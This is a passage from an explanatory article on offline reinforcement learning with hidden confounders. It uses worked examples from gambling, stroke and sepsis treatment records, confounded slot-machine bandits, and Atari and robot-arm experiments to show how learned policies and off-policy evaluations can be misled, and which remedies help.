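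Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favourable account of the basic idea. Suppose every episode either succeeds or fails, and success is what we care about. Russo proves that imitating the successful episodes never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. In the example with the good and bad actions, it raises the rate from 2 per cent to 50. But the improvement can be very small. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and the recorded agents choose them equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 per cent of the possible improvement.

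On this account, the trouble in the gambling problem comes from how success is defined. Russo describes a definition that stays faithful to average return. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the choice between a sure 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 100, the sure thing succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the long shot 1 per cent. If the recorded agents took each equally often, the new policy takes the sure thing 91 per cent of the time and has an average return of about 9.2.

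A more common practice is to count any return above some threshold as a success. Russo simulated 100 slot machines, of which 99 had volatile payouts averaging 0.5 and one had steady payouts averaging 0.9. Fairly high thresholds worked better than the faithful labels because they distinguished the steady machine more sharply from the others. But very high thresholds favoured the volatile machines, which occasionally paid more than the steady one.

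Russo left open whether repeating the procedure from each improved policy eventually finds the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that it does for a broad class of problems, as long as the initial policy sometimes takes the required actions. In the example with the good and bad actions, the share of good choices rises from 1 per cent to 50, then 99, then 99.99. Progress is slower when the actions are nearly equally good, and the general guarantee for tasks with many steps is much weaker than the one for a single choice.

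These results matter because developers of language models often sample many answers, keep the good ones and train on them. Writing text is also a favourable case because the environment is deterministic and only adds each chosen word to the text. Russo shows that in deterministic settings, a policy that imitates the successful episodes closely enough will perform as well as expected, with no penalty for ending up in unfamiliar situations.

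Robotics researchers have moved from conditioning on the return to conditioning on an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the policy would usually do. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train one network to predict how long a robot will take to finish its task. If the robot then makes enough progress compared with the prediction, its action gets the label "Advantage: positive". A second network learns to predict actions from these labels, and the engineers run it with the positive label. After practising with this method, robots more than doubled their successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved their failures. The practice data also included corrections by human operators, so the improvement isn't all due to conditioning. *ALIGN* (2026) predicts the label directly instead of first estimating a score.

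Conditioning on advantage removes only some of the effect of luck. In a long task, it can keep good luck near the end from making an early action look better. But if the label depends on what happened next in a single recording, good luck straight after an action still makes that action look better. In the gambling problem, subtracting a prediction would shift every return by the same amount, so winning gambles would look as good as before relative to the other outcomes.

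### P(a | R) is not E[R | a]

An evidential decision theorist with the gambling records would compare E[R | a] for the three actions, find 1, −2.5 and −5, and take the safe action. A causal decision theorist would do the same, because the recorded agents chose at random, so there is no hidden confounder and E[R | a] equals E[R | do(a)]. CQL gets a perfect score by estimating these same values.

The return-conditioned policy starts from a good outcome and predicts which act came before it, whereas EDT starts from an act and estimates how good the outcome will be. The policy's choices therefore don't depend on how bad the other outcomes are. If losing the gamble cost 6,000 instead of 6, the records with a return of 1 would be unchanged and the policy would still gamble a third of the time, so it fails the payoff test for acting like an evidential decision theorist.

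It also depends on how often the recorded agents took each act, which EDT ignores. If 90 per cent of them had taken the first gamble and 10 per cent the safe action, a policy told to achieve a return of 1 would gamble 82 per cent of the time, although the values of E[R | a] would stay the same.

In the smoking survey, a common cause makes the act and the bad outcome correlate among everyone. The gambling records have a different causal graph:

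gamble → return ← luck

Here the action and luck are independent, and they become correlated only when we select episodes by return, which depends on both. The policy then acts as if its luck will match that of the selected episodes. But a target set by an engineer is no evidence of good luck, much as a self-deluded model's own action is no evidence of what the expert knew.

There would again be a hidden confounder if the recorded agents could tell when the first gamble was going to win and took it only then. The gamble would yield 1 every time in the records, and its ordinary Q-value would be as high as the safe action's.

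Russo's faithful labels bring return-conditioning closer to EDT. In a single choice, each round multiplies an act's probability by its average rescaled return, so after many rounds the policy settles on the act with the highest E[R | a]. Which act that is depends on the data used to compute the averages. If an engineer kept reusing the smoking survey, the policy would end up abstaining, like the offline Q-learner, but it would end up smoking if the engineer collected new records with the latest policy before each round.

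## Treatment policies learned from patient records

Doctors tend to give the most intensive treatments to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, so a treatment can correlate in hospital records with deaths it didn't cause. This makes medicine the closest real counterpart to the smoking lesion, with the severity of the illness in place of the lesion. Medical researchers call the problem confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome. *Mendelian randomization* gives the example of statins, which can correlate with death because many people who take them already have cardiovascular disease.

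Severity is hard to account for because the records don't fully capture it. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, warns that insurance and billing data may contain little or nothing about it. Hospital records may mention the reason for a treatment only in free text that researchers can't use.

The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. When the aim of care changes from cure to comfort, doctors withdraw treatment, and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. If the records omit the change of aim, going without treatment looks deadlier than it was. Liao and colleagues warn that a policy learned from such records may also copy the withdrawals and recommend them when they are unsafe.

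### A treatment that helps everyone

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital, half of them severely ill. A treatment raises everyone's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, from 50 to 60 per cent in severe cases and from 85 to 95 per cent in mild ones. The doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
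| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| All | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

If nobody recorded severity, an offline learner has only the bottom row to learn from. Its Q-values, which are E[U | a] as in the smoking survey, are 0.67 for treating and 0.78 for not treating, so the policy never treats anyone. But half of its patients will be severe cases, so only 67.5 per cent will survive, rather than the estimated 78 per cent. The doctors saved 72.5 per cent, and treating everyone would have saved 77.5 per cent.

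A doctor who followed EDT would not make this mistake, because she can see how ill each patient is, and treated patients do better in both of the first two rows. Even if she couldn't see how ill they were, she should still treat them if she knew that her choices, unlike those in the records, would be independent of severity.

The proviso might not hold in a real hospital. If doctors took the policy's output as advice and overruled it for patients who looked very ill, severity would again affect treatment, and the new records would have the same problem as the old ones.

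### Evaluating a policy on the same records

Trying out a policy on patients could kill some of them, so researchers first estimate how well it would do from records of what doctors did. This is called off-policy evaluation. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the main methods:

- The direct method trains a model to predict the outcome from the patient's recorded state and treatment, then averages its predictions for the treatments that the policy would choose.
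- Importance sampling reweights the recorded outcomes. Each one's weight is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors would.
- Doubly robust estimation starts with the direct method and uses importance sampling to correct its errors.

Apply these to the policy that never treats. The direct method predicts 78 per cent survival. For importance sampling, the doctors appear to leave half of all patients untreated, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated one gets 0:

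(2 × 390) / 1,000 = 0.78

The doubly robust estimate is also 0.78, because the direct method's errors among untreated patients average to zero. All three methods therefore find that the policy beats the doctors by 5.5 points, when it is really 5 points worse. They agree because they all take the untreated patients in the records to be typical. With severity recorded, the untreated severe cases would get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the untreated mild ones 1/0.8 = 1.25, which gives the right answer:

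(5 × 50 + 1.25 × 340) / 1,000 = 0.675

Off-policy evaluation can't expose a hidden confounder that misled the training, because it makes the same assumption as the training. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, point out that off-policy evaluation is a causal inference problem, and that its assumptions also can't be verified from the data.

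### An apparent gain in stroke care

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a promising result that disappeared on further examination. The data came from a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions, and the main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. A policy chose one of six options in the acute phase and again at discharge. Five were regimens of drugs that prevent clots, two of which also included a statin, and the sixth was conservative treatment without clot-preventing drugs. The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

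Rhee tried five families of algorithm (three kinds of Q-learning, Decision Transformer and behavioural cloning) and 14 versions of the reward, though not every combination. When all five used the same reward, Rhee found no evidence that any of them beat the doctors. Rhee then trained CQL, the conservative form of Q-learning, with several rewards on the more recent patients. Rhee estimated each policy's value with a separate network, using a direct method called fitted Q-evaluation. The policies' own Q-values would have been a poor guide, since they were 5 to 131 times as large as these estimates across about 450 training runs.

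| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Standard, corrected for severity | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| With the penalty, both parts corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability after one year, corrected | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The first two rows look like evidence that the policy beats the doctors, although the gains are small. The smallest difference that would matter clinically is one point of disability, which is worth 0.167 on this scale, so even a gain of 0.0101 is about 6 per cent of that.

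The corrections address what Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding. A patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. A model given only the patient's condition before treatment could explain 70 per cent of the variation. When the reward is based on disability, differences in severity can therefore appear in the evaluation as effects of treatment. Rhee subtracted the model's prediction from the actual disability, so that the reward measured whether patients did better or worse than expected. With the early-deterioration penalty included, correcting only the final reward changed the estimated gain from +0.0101 to -0.0065. Correcting the penalty as well brought the estimate to +0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

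This differs from the smoking lesion because the policy could observe severity, which was among its 421 features. In theory, the correction shouldn't have changed the gap between the policy and the doctors, because subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's condition before treatment changes the value of every policy equally. But the gap shrank, which suggests that the evaluation hadn't properly separated severity from treatment. One possible reason is that the prediction model used 743 features, including some that the policy and its evaluator lacked.

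In the three-month comparison, the corrected reward also left out the standard reward's extra penalty for death and its bonus for a very good recovery, so some of the drop may come from measuring a different outcome. The one-year comparison is better evidence because its two rewards differ only in what they subtract from the disability score, and there the gain vanished.

Rhee also says that confounding by indication normally makes treatments look harmful but here made the learned policy look good, and attributes the reversal to the reward. The hospital example suggests a simpler explanation. The treatment looked harmful there, so the policy looked good because it withheld it. A learner picks whichever acts the confounding favours, so its policy will tend to look good whether the treatments look harmful or helpful.

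The correction could have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it absorbs at most 27 per cent of a treatment's effect, which would raise +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still too small to matter much. A simpler method without reinforcement learning gave a similar result, with the apparent benefit of statins falling by 75 per cent after the same correction. There was also little room for improvement, because these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely and 98.3 per cent of the features didn't change between the two decisions. The study is therefore good evidence against this gain, but weak evidence about what offline learning could do elsewhere. It also gives reason to doubt three widely cited papers that reported improvements of 10 to 32 per cent over doctors, since Rhee found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation or corrected the reward.

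### Sepsis and the random doctor

Researchers have studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more than any other problem in this field. Every four hours, a treatment policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Luo and colleagues compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one imitated the doctors. The other five were naive rules that no hospital would use, such as choosing doses at random.

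The naive rules sometimes scored higher than the learned policies. With a reward based on a standard early-warning score, a common form of importance sampling estimated −3.84 for random doses, −4.10 for CQL and −4.22 for the imitator, where higher is better. The doctors' actual result was −4.39. Doubly robust estimation rated all ten policies above the doctors, including the one that gave no drugs. Its second-highest rating went to always giving the maximum dose of both drugs. The best algorithm also changed with the reward.

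Hidden severity may not explain these results, because importance sampling gives the most weight to treatments that doctors rarely chose, and Luo and colleagues found that their model of the doctors was least accurate for those treatments. Still, an evaluation that scores random doses above doctors' choices can't confirm that a learned policy is better than the doctors. CQL did beat the imitator on nearly every measure in at least one group of patients.

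Spear and colleagues checked covariate balance, as medical statisticians routinely do. If the importance weights are right, patients who received different treatments should look alike after weighting. In the hospital example with severity recorded, each of the 400 treated severe cases has a weight of 1.25, and each of the 100 treated mild cases has a weight of 5. Each group then counts as 500 patients, which matches the even split between severe and mild cases among all arrivals.

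In the sepsis data, weighting improved the balance among patients held out from training for only the first two of up to 18 time steps, or the first four when the policy chose only the fluid dose. One reason is that 25 options at each step allow 15,625 treatment sequences after just three steps, so very few patients share any one sequence. The weights are also multiplied together from step to step and become enormous.

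Spear and colleagues show that two common ways of controlling the weights, capping them and dividing them by their average, only appear to solve the problem. Once all the weights have reached the cap, for example, they are equal, and the comparison is the same as an unweighted one. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or this check can't assess such long sequences. In either case, nobody has yet shown that the studies are statistically robust.

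Passing the check wouldn't have shown that the survival estimate was accurate, because the check can compare only recorded features. In the hospital example, weights calculated without severity might balance age and sex perfectly and still give an estimate of 78 per cent survival for the policy that never treats. The four-hour steps may also make the evaluation less reliable. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that standard off-policy evaluation can fail to detect drops in performance when researchers force irregularly timed records into regular intervals.

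### Recording severity, or allowing for it

The most direct remedy is to record severity and compare patients who were equally ill. In the hospital example, the learner would then estimate a benefit of 10 points in both groups. This assumes that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and survival, and that they are accurate. If 10 per cent of patients were randomly recorded in the wrong severity group, the apparent benefit would shrink from 10 points to 0.2.

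When severity isn't recorded, researchers can use other variables as clues to it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a clinic where doctors treat high-risk patients more aggressively but don't record the risk. A model that used such clues predicted the patients' progress more accurately than one that didn't. But the clues have to carry enough information about the risk, which is hard to check without observing it. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* also recommends comparing patients on one drug with patients on another active drug, rather than with untreated patients. This helps if doctors prescribe both drugs to similar people.

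Sensitivity analysis accepts that something may be missing and asks how much it would have to matter. A popular version, the E-value, starts from the ratio between two groups' risks, RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the hospital example, 33 per cent of treated patients die and 22 per cent of untreated ones, so RR is 1.5 and E is about 2.4. A hidden factor could explain away the apparent harm if it were 2.4 times as common among treated patients and made death 2.4 times as likely. Severe illness is 4 times as common among treated patients and makes death at least 3.3 times as likely, so it exceeds both thresholds. The analysis can't establish whether such a factor exists, so someone who knows the hospital has to judge that.

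Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, but this figure measures statistical precision more than resistance to confounding. An E-value that high would normally be evidence that no plausible confounder could explain the gain, and Rhee concludes that E-values miss confounding that enters through the reward. But E-values are defined for ratios of risks, and the gain is a difference between two policies, so Rhee converted it into a ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. More patients would reduce the standard error and raise the E-value, even if a confounder of the same strength could still explain the gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard, and other assumptions about the standard error gave E-values of 36 and 302.

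When treatment involves a series of decisions, a hidden factor can affect each one, which can make the range of possible results too wide to be useful. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) narrows the range by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision. In a sepsis simulation with a confounding level of 5, this method could distinguish a policy with antibiotics from one without them at assumed levels up to 5.6, while a simpler method could not do so above 1.75. The assumption may suit a patient's first treatment in hospital, but it is less plausible if doctors keep reacting to something unrecorded.

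### Several worlds that fit the records

Sensitivity analysis usually checks a policy that already exists. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) instead builds uncertainty about hidden factors into training. This uncertainty arises because different "worlds", each with its own hidden factors, can produce identical records. The bottom row of the hospital table could come from a world where severity explains the difference in survival, or from one where all patients are alike and the treatment kills. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal which world is real.

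Their method trains several models that all fit the records but make different assumptions about the hidden factor. It then lowers the Q-value of any action on which the models disagree:

penalised Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × variance of Q(s, a) across the worlds

The engineer sets λ to control how cautious the policy is.

Pace and colleagues tested this on records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays, creating confounders by deleting columns such as age and diagnosis. With nothing deleted, the new method scored 67.6 and ordinary CQL 68.2, a difference within the margin of error. With 14 columns deleted, CQL fell to 59.3, about the same as a behavioural clone, while the new method scored 62.2. When the deleted column had little influence on treatment, the method usually made no clear difference. The evaluation could use the deleted columns, so it avoided the bias caused by deleting them,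 but it couldn't correct for anything the hospital had never recorded. Pace and colleagues say important information, such as medical history, was missing from the start. Six clinicians also ranked the policies' treatments blindly, and their rankings supported the new method.

The penalty helps only if the outcome of the wrong action differs more between the worlds than the outcome of the right one. In the hospital example, both differ by 10.5 points. Survival without treatment is 78 per cent in the world where treatment kills and 67.5 per cent in the real one, while survival with treatment is 67 and 77.5 per cent respectively. With these two worlds, both actions therefore get the same penalty, and the policy still never treats anyone. The sepsis simulation that Pace and colleagues used was more favourable, because the hidden factor (whether the patient had diabetes) confounded the effects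 of only one treatment, vasopressors.

### Trials and substitutes for them

A randomised trial works even if nobody knows what the hidden factor is. If a coin toss decided who got the treatment in the hospital example, about half the patients in each group would be severe cases, and survival would be 77.5 per cent with treatment and 67.5 per cent without. The obstacles to running trials are mostly practical. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* lists cost and ethics among the reasons many trials never take place. Applying a trial's results also means assuming that its participants resemble the patients who will later get the treatment, and Liao and colleagues note that these groups may differ in income, genes or health.

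Inherited genetic differences can sometimes stand in for random assignment of treatment. *Mendelian randomization* describes a method that compares people with different versions of the gene that statins act on. Heart disease can't change which version someone inherited, so the comparison avoids the bias that comes from doctors prescribing statins to people at risk. The method assumes that the gene affects survival only in the way the drug would.

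Rhee tried a similar approach with hospitals, since some prescribed anticoagulants much more readily than others. If patients ended up at their hospital more or less by chance, comparing the hospitals would be almost as good as a trial. But 10 of 28 checks found significant differences between hospitals that prescribed more and those that prescribed less, so Rhee did not treat the resulting estimate as causal.

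## Bandits and Atari games with hidden confounders

A randomised trial measures how well each option works on average, but an agent that relies on the average may ignore something it knows about its own case. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) describe a casino bandit problem in which a gambler who relies on experiments, even perfect ones, wins less often than she could.

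### The greedy casino

The casino has two slot machines. Which one a gambler prefers depends on whether she is drunk and whether the machine lights are blinking. Sober gamblers prefer machine 1 when the lights are steady and machine 2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The four combinations are equally common. The gamblers don't know about this pattern, but the casino does, and its machines can sense who is drunk and adjust the chance of winning:

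| | Machine 1 wins | Machine 2 wins | Gambler prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, steady lights | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Sober, blinking lights | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| Drunk, steady lights | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Drunk, blinking lights | 20% | 40% | 1 |

Gamblers who play the machine they prefer win 15 per cent of the time on either machine, though the law requires a win rate of at least 30 per cent. A state inspector tests the casino by paying gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. They win exactly 30 per cent of the time on each machine, so the casino passes.

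E[Y | a] is 0.15 and E[Y | do(a)] is 0.30 for both machines, where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Neither average differs between the machines, so standard bandit algorithms do no better than a coin toss. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that conditional probabilities estimated from online data are also causal probabilities. That holds for these algorithms, since 30 per cent is the effect of playing either machine. But choosing at random discards the gambler's preference, which is evidence about the hidden states. If she prefers machine 1, she is either sober with steady lights or drunk with blinking ones, and machine 2 is better in both cases.

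Bareinboim and colleagues therefore have the agent stop just before it acts, record the action it was about to take (its intent), and then choose the action with the highest

E[Y_a | intent]

This is the average reward that agents with the same intent would get from action a. For a gambler who intends to play machine 1, the two values are

E[Y₁ | intent 1] = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

E[Y₂ | intent 1] = (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45

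The same numbers apply in reverse if she intends to play machine 2. She should always play the machine she doesn't intend to play, which wins 45 per cent of the time. Seeing the hidden states wouldn't help her further, because that machine is better in every row.

She can work this out without the payout table. Half of the people whom the inspector sent to machine 1 would have played it anyway, and people like them win 15 per cent of the time. The overall average was 30 per cent, so

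0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y₁ | intent 2]

and the missing value is 0.45.

This algebra needs exactly two options. In *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) describe a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20 per cent of the time by following their preferences and 40 per cent by playing at random. A gambler who goes against their intent there has three machines to choose from. An agent can still experiment if it keeps a separate average for each combination of intent and action. Forney and colleagues prove that assigning actions at random to agents with the same intent measures E[Y_a | intent] for any number of actions. In their payout table, the best machine for each intent wins 60 per cent of the time.

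Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the two-machine casino, each lasting 1,000 rounds. They measured regret, the number of wins lost compared with always playing the best machine. They also tried a second casino, where people who choose machine 1 win 40 per cent of the time and people who choose machine 2 win 15 per cent, but in a randomised trial the win rates are 35 and 37.5 per cent.

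| Algorithm | Regret, first casino | Regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| The same, given the intent | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| The same, also using other gamblers' records | 0.94 | 4.71 |

We should expect the first number, because playing at random loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per round, or 150 in 1,000 rounds. The records help because they already show how often following one's intent wins, so the algorithm only has to learn how often going against it wins.

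The approaches differ more clearly in the second casino. A learner that only watched other gamblers would choose machine 1 and expect to win 40 per cent of the time, but would win 35 per cent. A learner that relied on the trial would choose machine 2 and win 37.5 per cent of the time. A learner that went against its own intent would again win 45 per cent of the time.

### Intent and the urge to smoke

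The intent-based rule, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the "counterfactual decision criterion", agrees with CDT, although its name may make it sound like a rival to both EDT and CDT. A causal decision theorist uses everything she knows when she acts, including her intent, so she would already choose by E[Y | do(a), intent], the same quantity the rule uses. An evidential decision theorist would agree with her if the experiments recorded intent, because among agents with the same intent, an action chosen at random is no further evidence about the hidden states.

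The intent resembles the urge in the tickle defence because both are signs of a hidden cause, and the agent can notice both before acting. But smoking is the better choice with or without the urge, so recording the urge only removes a misleading correlation. In the casino, which machine is better depends on the agent's intent, so a causal decision theorist needs to know the intent too.

Mistakes in recording the intent also do less harm here than in the smoking survey. There, the offline learner abstained again when only 2 per cent of people misreported their urge. If gamblers misreported their intent 10 per cent of the time, going against the reported intent would still win 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 42 per cent of the time. This is because the gambler's algorithm chooses the final action itself, whereas the people in the survey chose their own acts, so any error in the recorded urge let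 the lesion affect the learner's estimates again.

Forney and colleagues define intent as the action that would result from the observed and hidden influences without any intervention, so only the gambler's first inclination counts. This keeps the rule from leading in circles. If she prefers machine 1 but decides to play machine 2, that decision isn't a new intent that would make her switch back, because changing her mind doesn't change the hidden influences, such as whether she is drunk.

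A more serious limit is that many programs' intent is uninformative. If a program's first choice depends only on inputs that it also remembers, recording that choice adds no information. The method is useful when a hidden factor influences the first choice, as it might when a program advises a doctor who already has a hunch about the patient.

### Putting a floor under each action

An agent that can't experiment may still be able to work out how bad an action could be. Suppose we have only watched ordinary gamblers in the first casino, and want to know how often people would win if everyone played machine 1. Half of them did play it, and won 15 per cent of the time. The other half might have won never or always, so the answer lies between

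0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075

and

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.575

The economist Charles Manski pioneered bounds of this kind. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the lower one to a sequence of decisions, using what it calls the causal Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The causal version does this only for the share of cases in which the demonstrator took the action:

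Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) × [average reward + γ × average value of the next state] + P(not a | s) × [lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst state]

The averages come from the records in which the demonstrator took action a in state s. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the Q_low of its best action, so the program has to apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

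The paper's main example is the Atari game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. The demonstrator sees the whole screen and tends to aim for the centre only when its opponent is stuck near a corner. The learner's screen hides the opponent, so centre shots look better than they are.

Here is one step with made-up numbers. Let γ be 0.9, the lowest reward −1 and the value of the worst state −2. In some state, the demonstrator aims for the centre 20 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 1, and for a corner 80 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 0.4. Both shots lead to states worth 1 on average. An ordinary Q-learner prefers the centre:

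Q(centre) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Q(corner) = 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

The worst case is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, so the lower bounds are

Q_low(centre) = 0.2 × 1.9 + 0.8 × (−2.8) = −1.86

Q_low(corner) = 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × (−2.8) = 0.48

and the cautious learner aims for the corner.

### Twelve games with part of the screen hidden

DQN (deep Q-network) is a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to learn Q-values from screen images. Causal DQN, the paper's version, learns the lower bounds instead. Each recorded move updates the values of all actions, since it also shows that the demonstrator did not take the others. To find the worst state, the program samples states at random and uses the lowest value among them.

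The researchers tested it on twelve Atari games. An expert program that saw the full screen supplied the demonstrations, and the learners saw the screen with some areas masked. Each learner trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs. In the last row, scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN playing for itself | DQN using demonstrations | Causal DQN |
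|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,316.8 | 1,191.6 | 881.8 | 1,747.6 |
| Mean of all twelve, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal DQN beat the other learners in every game and the demonstrator in seven. In Gopher, the player protects carrots from a gopher. The demonstrator followed the gopher's movements through its tunnel. Causal DQN couldn't see the tunnel, so it waited near the middle and moved when the gopher started to dig out. This worked better than the demonstrator's strategy.

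The improvement is too large to be luck, but it may not come mainly from dealing with confounders. In half of the games, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the mask covered only the score and the remaining lives, which the researchers say shouldn't much affect how one plays. Ordinary DQN did badly in those games too. When learning from demonstrations, DQN can also overrate actions the demonstrator rarely takes, and the lower bound corrects this as well. Comparisons with a behavioural clone and with CQL, which also guards against this overrating, would help separate the two explanations, but the experiments included neither.

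The data weren't purely passive either, because the detailed version of the algorithm replaces some of the demonstrator's moves with random ones. The DQN that played for itself did begin to improve after about three million steps, so demonstrations may do more to save time than to make new behaviour possible.

With a second, stronger demonstrator, the rescaled mean was 0.55. Causal DQN scored higher in most games than with the first, but it lost at Boxing. The new demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask covered, so the records contained almost nothing about how to fight in the half the learner could see. When the researchers masked the left half instead, Causal DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

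### What caution costs

A worst-case bound can still favour the wrong action. Apply it to the smoking survey, where 38 per cent of people smoked and the lowest return was −100:

Q_low(smoke) = 0.38 × (−50.5) + 0.62 × (−100) ≈ −81.2

Q_low(abstain) = 0.62 × (−17.7) + 0.38 × (−100) ≈ −49

The cautious learner abstains, like the ordinary one. It avoids false optimism, since it predicts a payoff of at least −49 and gets −34, whereas the ordinary learner expected −17.7. But by the payoff test it is further from causal decision theory than the ordinary learner is, because it wouldn't start to smoke until smoking was worth about 95. The ordinary learner would start at 42.8, and a causal decision theorist at anything above 0.

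This happens because the bound rewards actions for being common. In a single choice that either succeeds or fails, with values of 1 and 0, the bound is

P(a) × P(success | a) = P(a and success)

which is proportional to P(a | success). It therefore ranks actions exactly as a policy that imitates successful episodes does. That is a good way to rank them if the demonstrator is an expert whose usual actions are good, as in the Atari games. It is a bad way if the best action is rare.

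Adding upper bounds doesn't settle the smoking decision. If the best return is +10, smoking is worth between −81.2 and −13 and abstaining between −49 and −7.2. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the survey which is better without further assumptions. The problem is worse in long tasks. If the demonstrator takes the learner's preferred action 80 per cent of the time at each step, after ten steps only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the weight is still on the recorded data.

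Sensitivity analysis can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strong the confounding is. If the range is still wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the estimate without collecting data that would resolve the confounding.

### Robot arms and a softer worst case

The causal Bellman equation also needs a short list of possible actions. A robot arm can move by any amount, so the probability that the demonstrator made exactly the same movement is zero. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), who also developed Causal DQN, deal with this in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's movements from the policy's. Its output D, between 0 and 1, replaces the probability of the recorded action. They also train several Q-networks, and use the lowest of their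 estimates as the worst case:

Q(s, a) = D(s, a) × average estimate + (1 − D(s, a)) × lowest estimate

A movement that looks like the demonstrator's gets the average estimate, and an unfamiliar one gets something closer to the lowest.

They tested this on 25 simulated tasks, such as moving cubes and solving button puzzles. The demonstrator knew the exact positions of the objects, while the learner saw small, blurry images in which the arm could block the view. The comparison is with the same method without the causal changes, called Flow Q-Learning. These are average success rates in percentages, with five tasks in each group and four runs per task:

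| Tasks | Flow Q-Learning | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 65 | 81 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 11 |
| Scene with several objects | 41 | 43 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 20 | 26 |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 11 | 13 |

Across the groups, the average rose by about a fifth, from 29 to 35 per cent. Compared with six other methods, the causal version was the best or within 5 per cent of the best in 19 of the 25 tasks. Much of the gain comes from a few tasks, such as one 3 × 3 puzzle in which success rose from 1 to 19 per cent. Many other tasks remained almost unsolved, which Li and colleagues think may have more to do with poor coverage in the data or the difficulty of learning from images.

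The lowest estimate may not measure confounding. Every network learns from the same records by the ordinary rule, although the slides for the paper describe the networks as representing different possible "realities" behind the same dataset. With enough data from the smoking survey, they would all converge on the same misleading values, and the lowest estimate would equal the average. Their disagreement shows where data are scarce, whereas the models of Pace and colleagues differ in their assumptions about the hidden factor. The method may therefore work mainly by keeping the policy close to movements that the demonstrator often made.

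Caution could hurt performance here too. Li and colleagues tried two, four and six Q-networks, and fewer generally worked better, perhaps because the minimum of many estimates is too pessimistic. When they let the policy continue training by acting for itself, they had to bring back the ordinary objective, at least for the new data, because the learner now chose its own actions from the images it could see. After this further training, the causal version was 8 per cent better than Flow Q-Learning on average and was the first method to solve one of the 4 × 4 puzzles completely.

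### A world model that leaves out the bear

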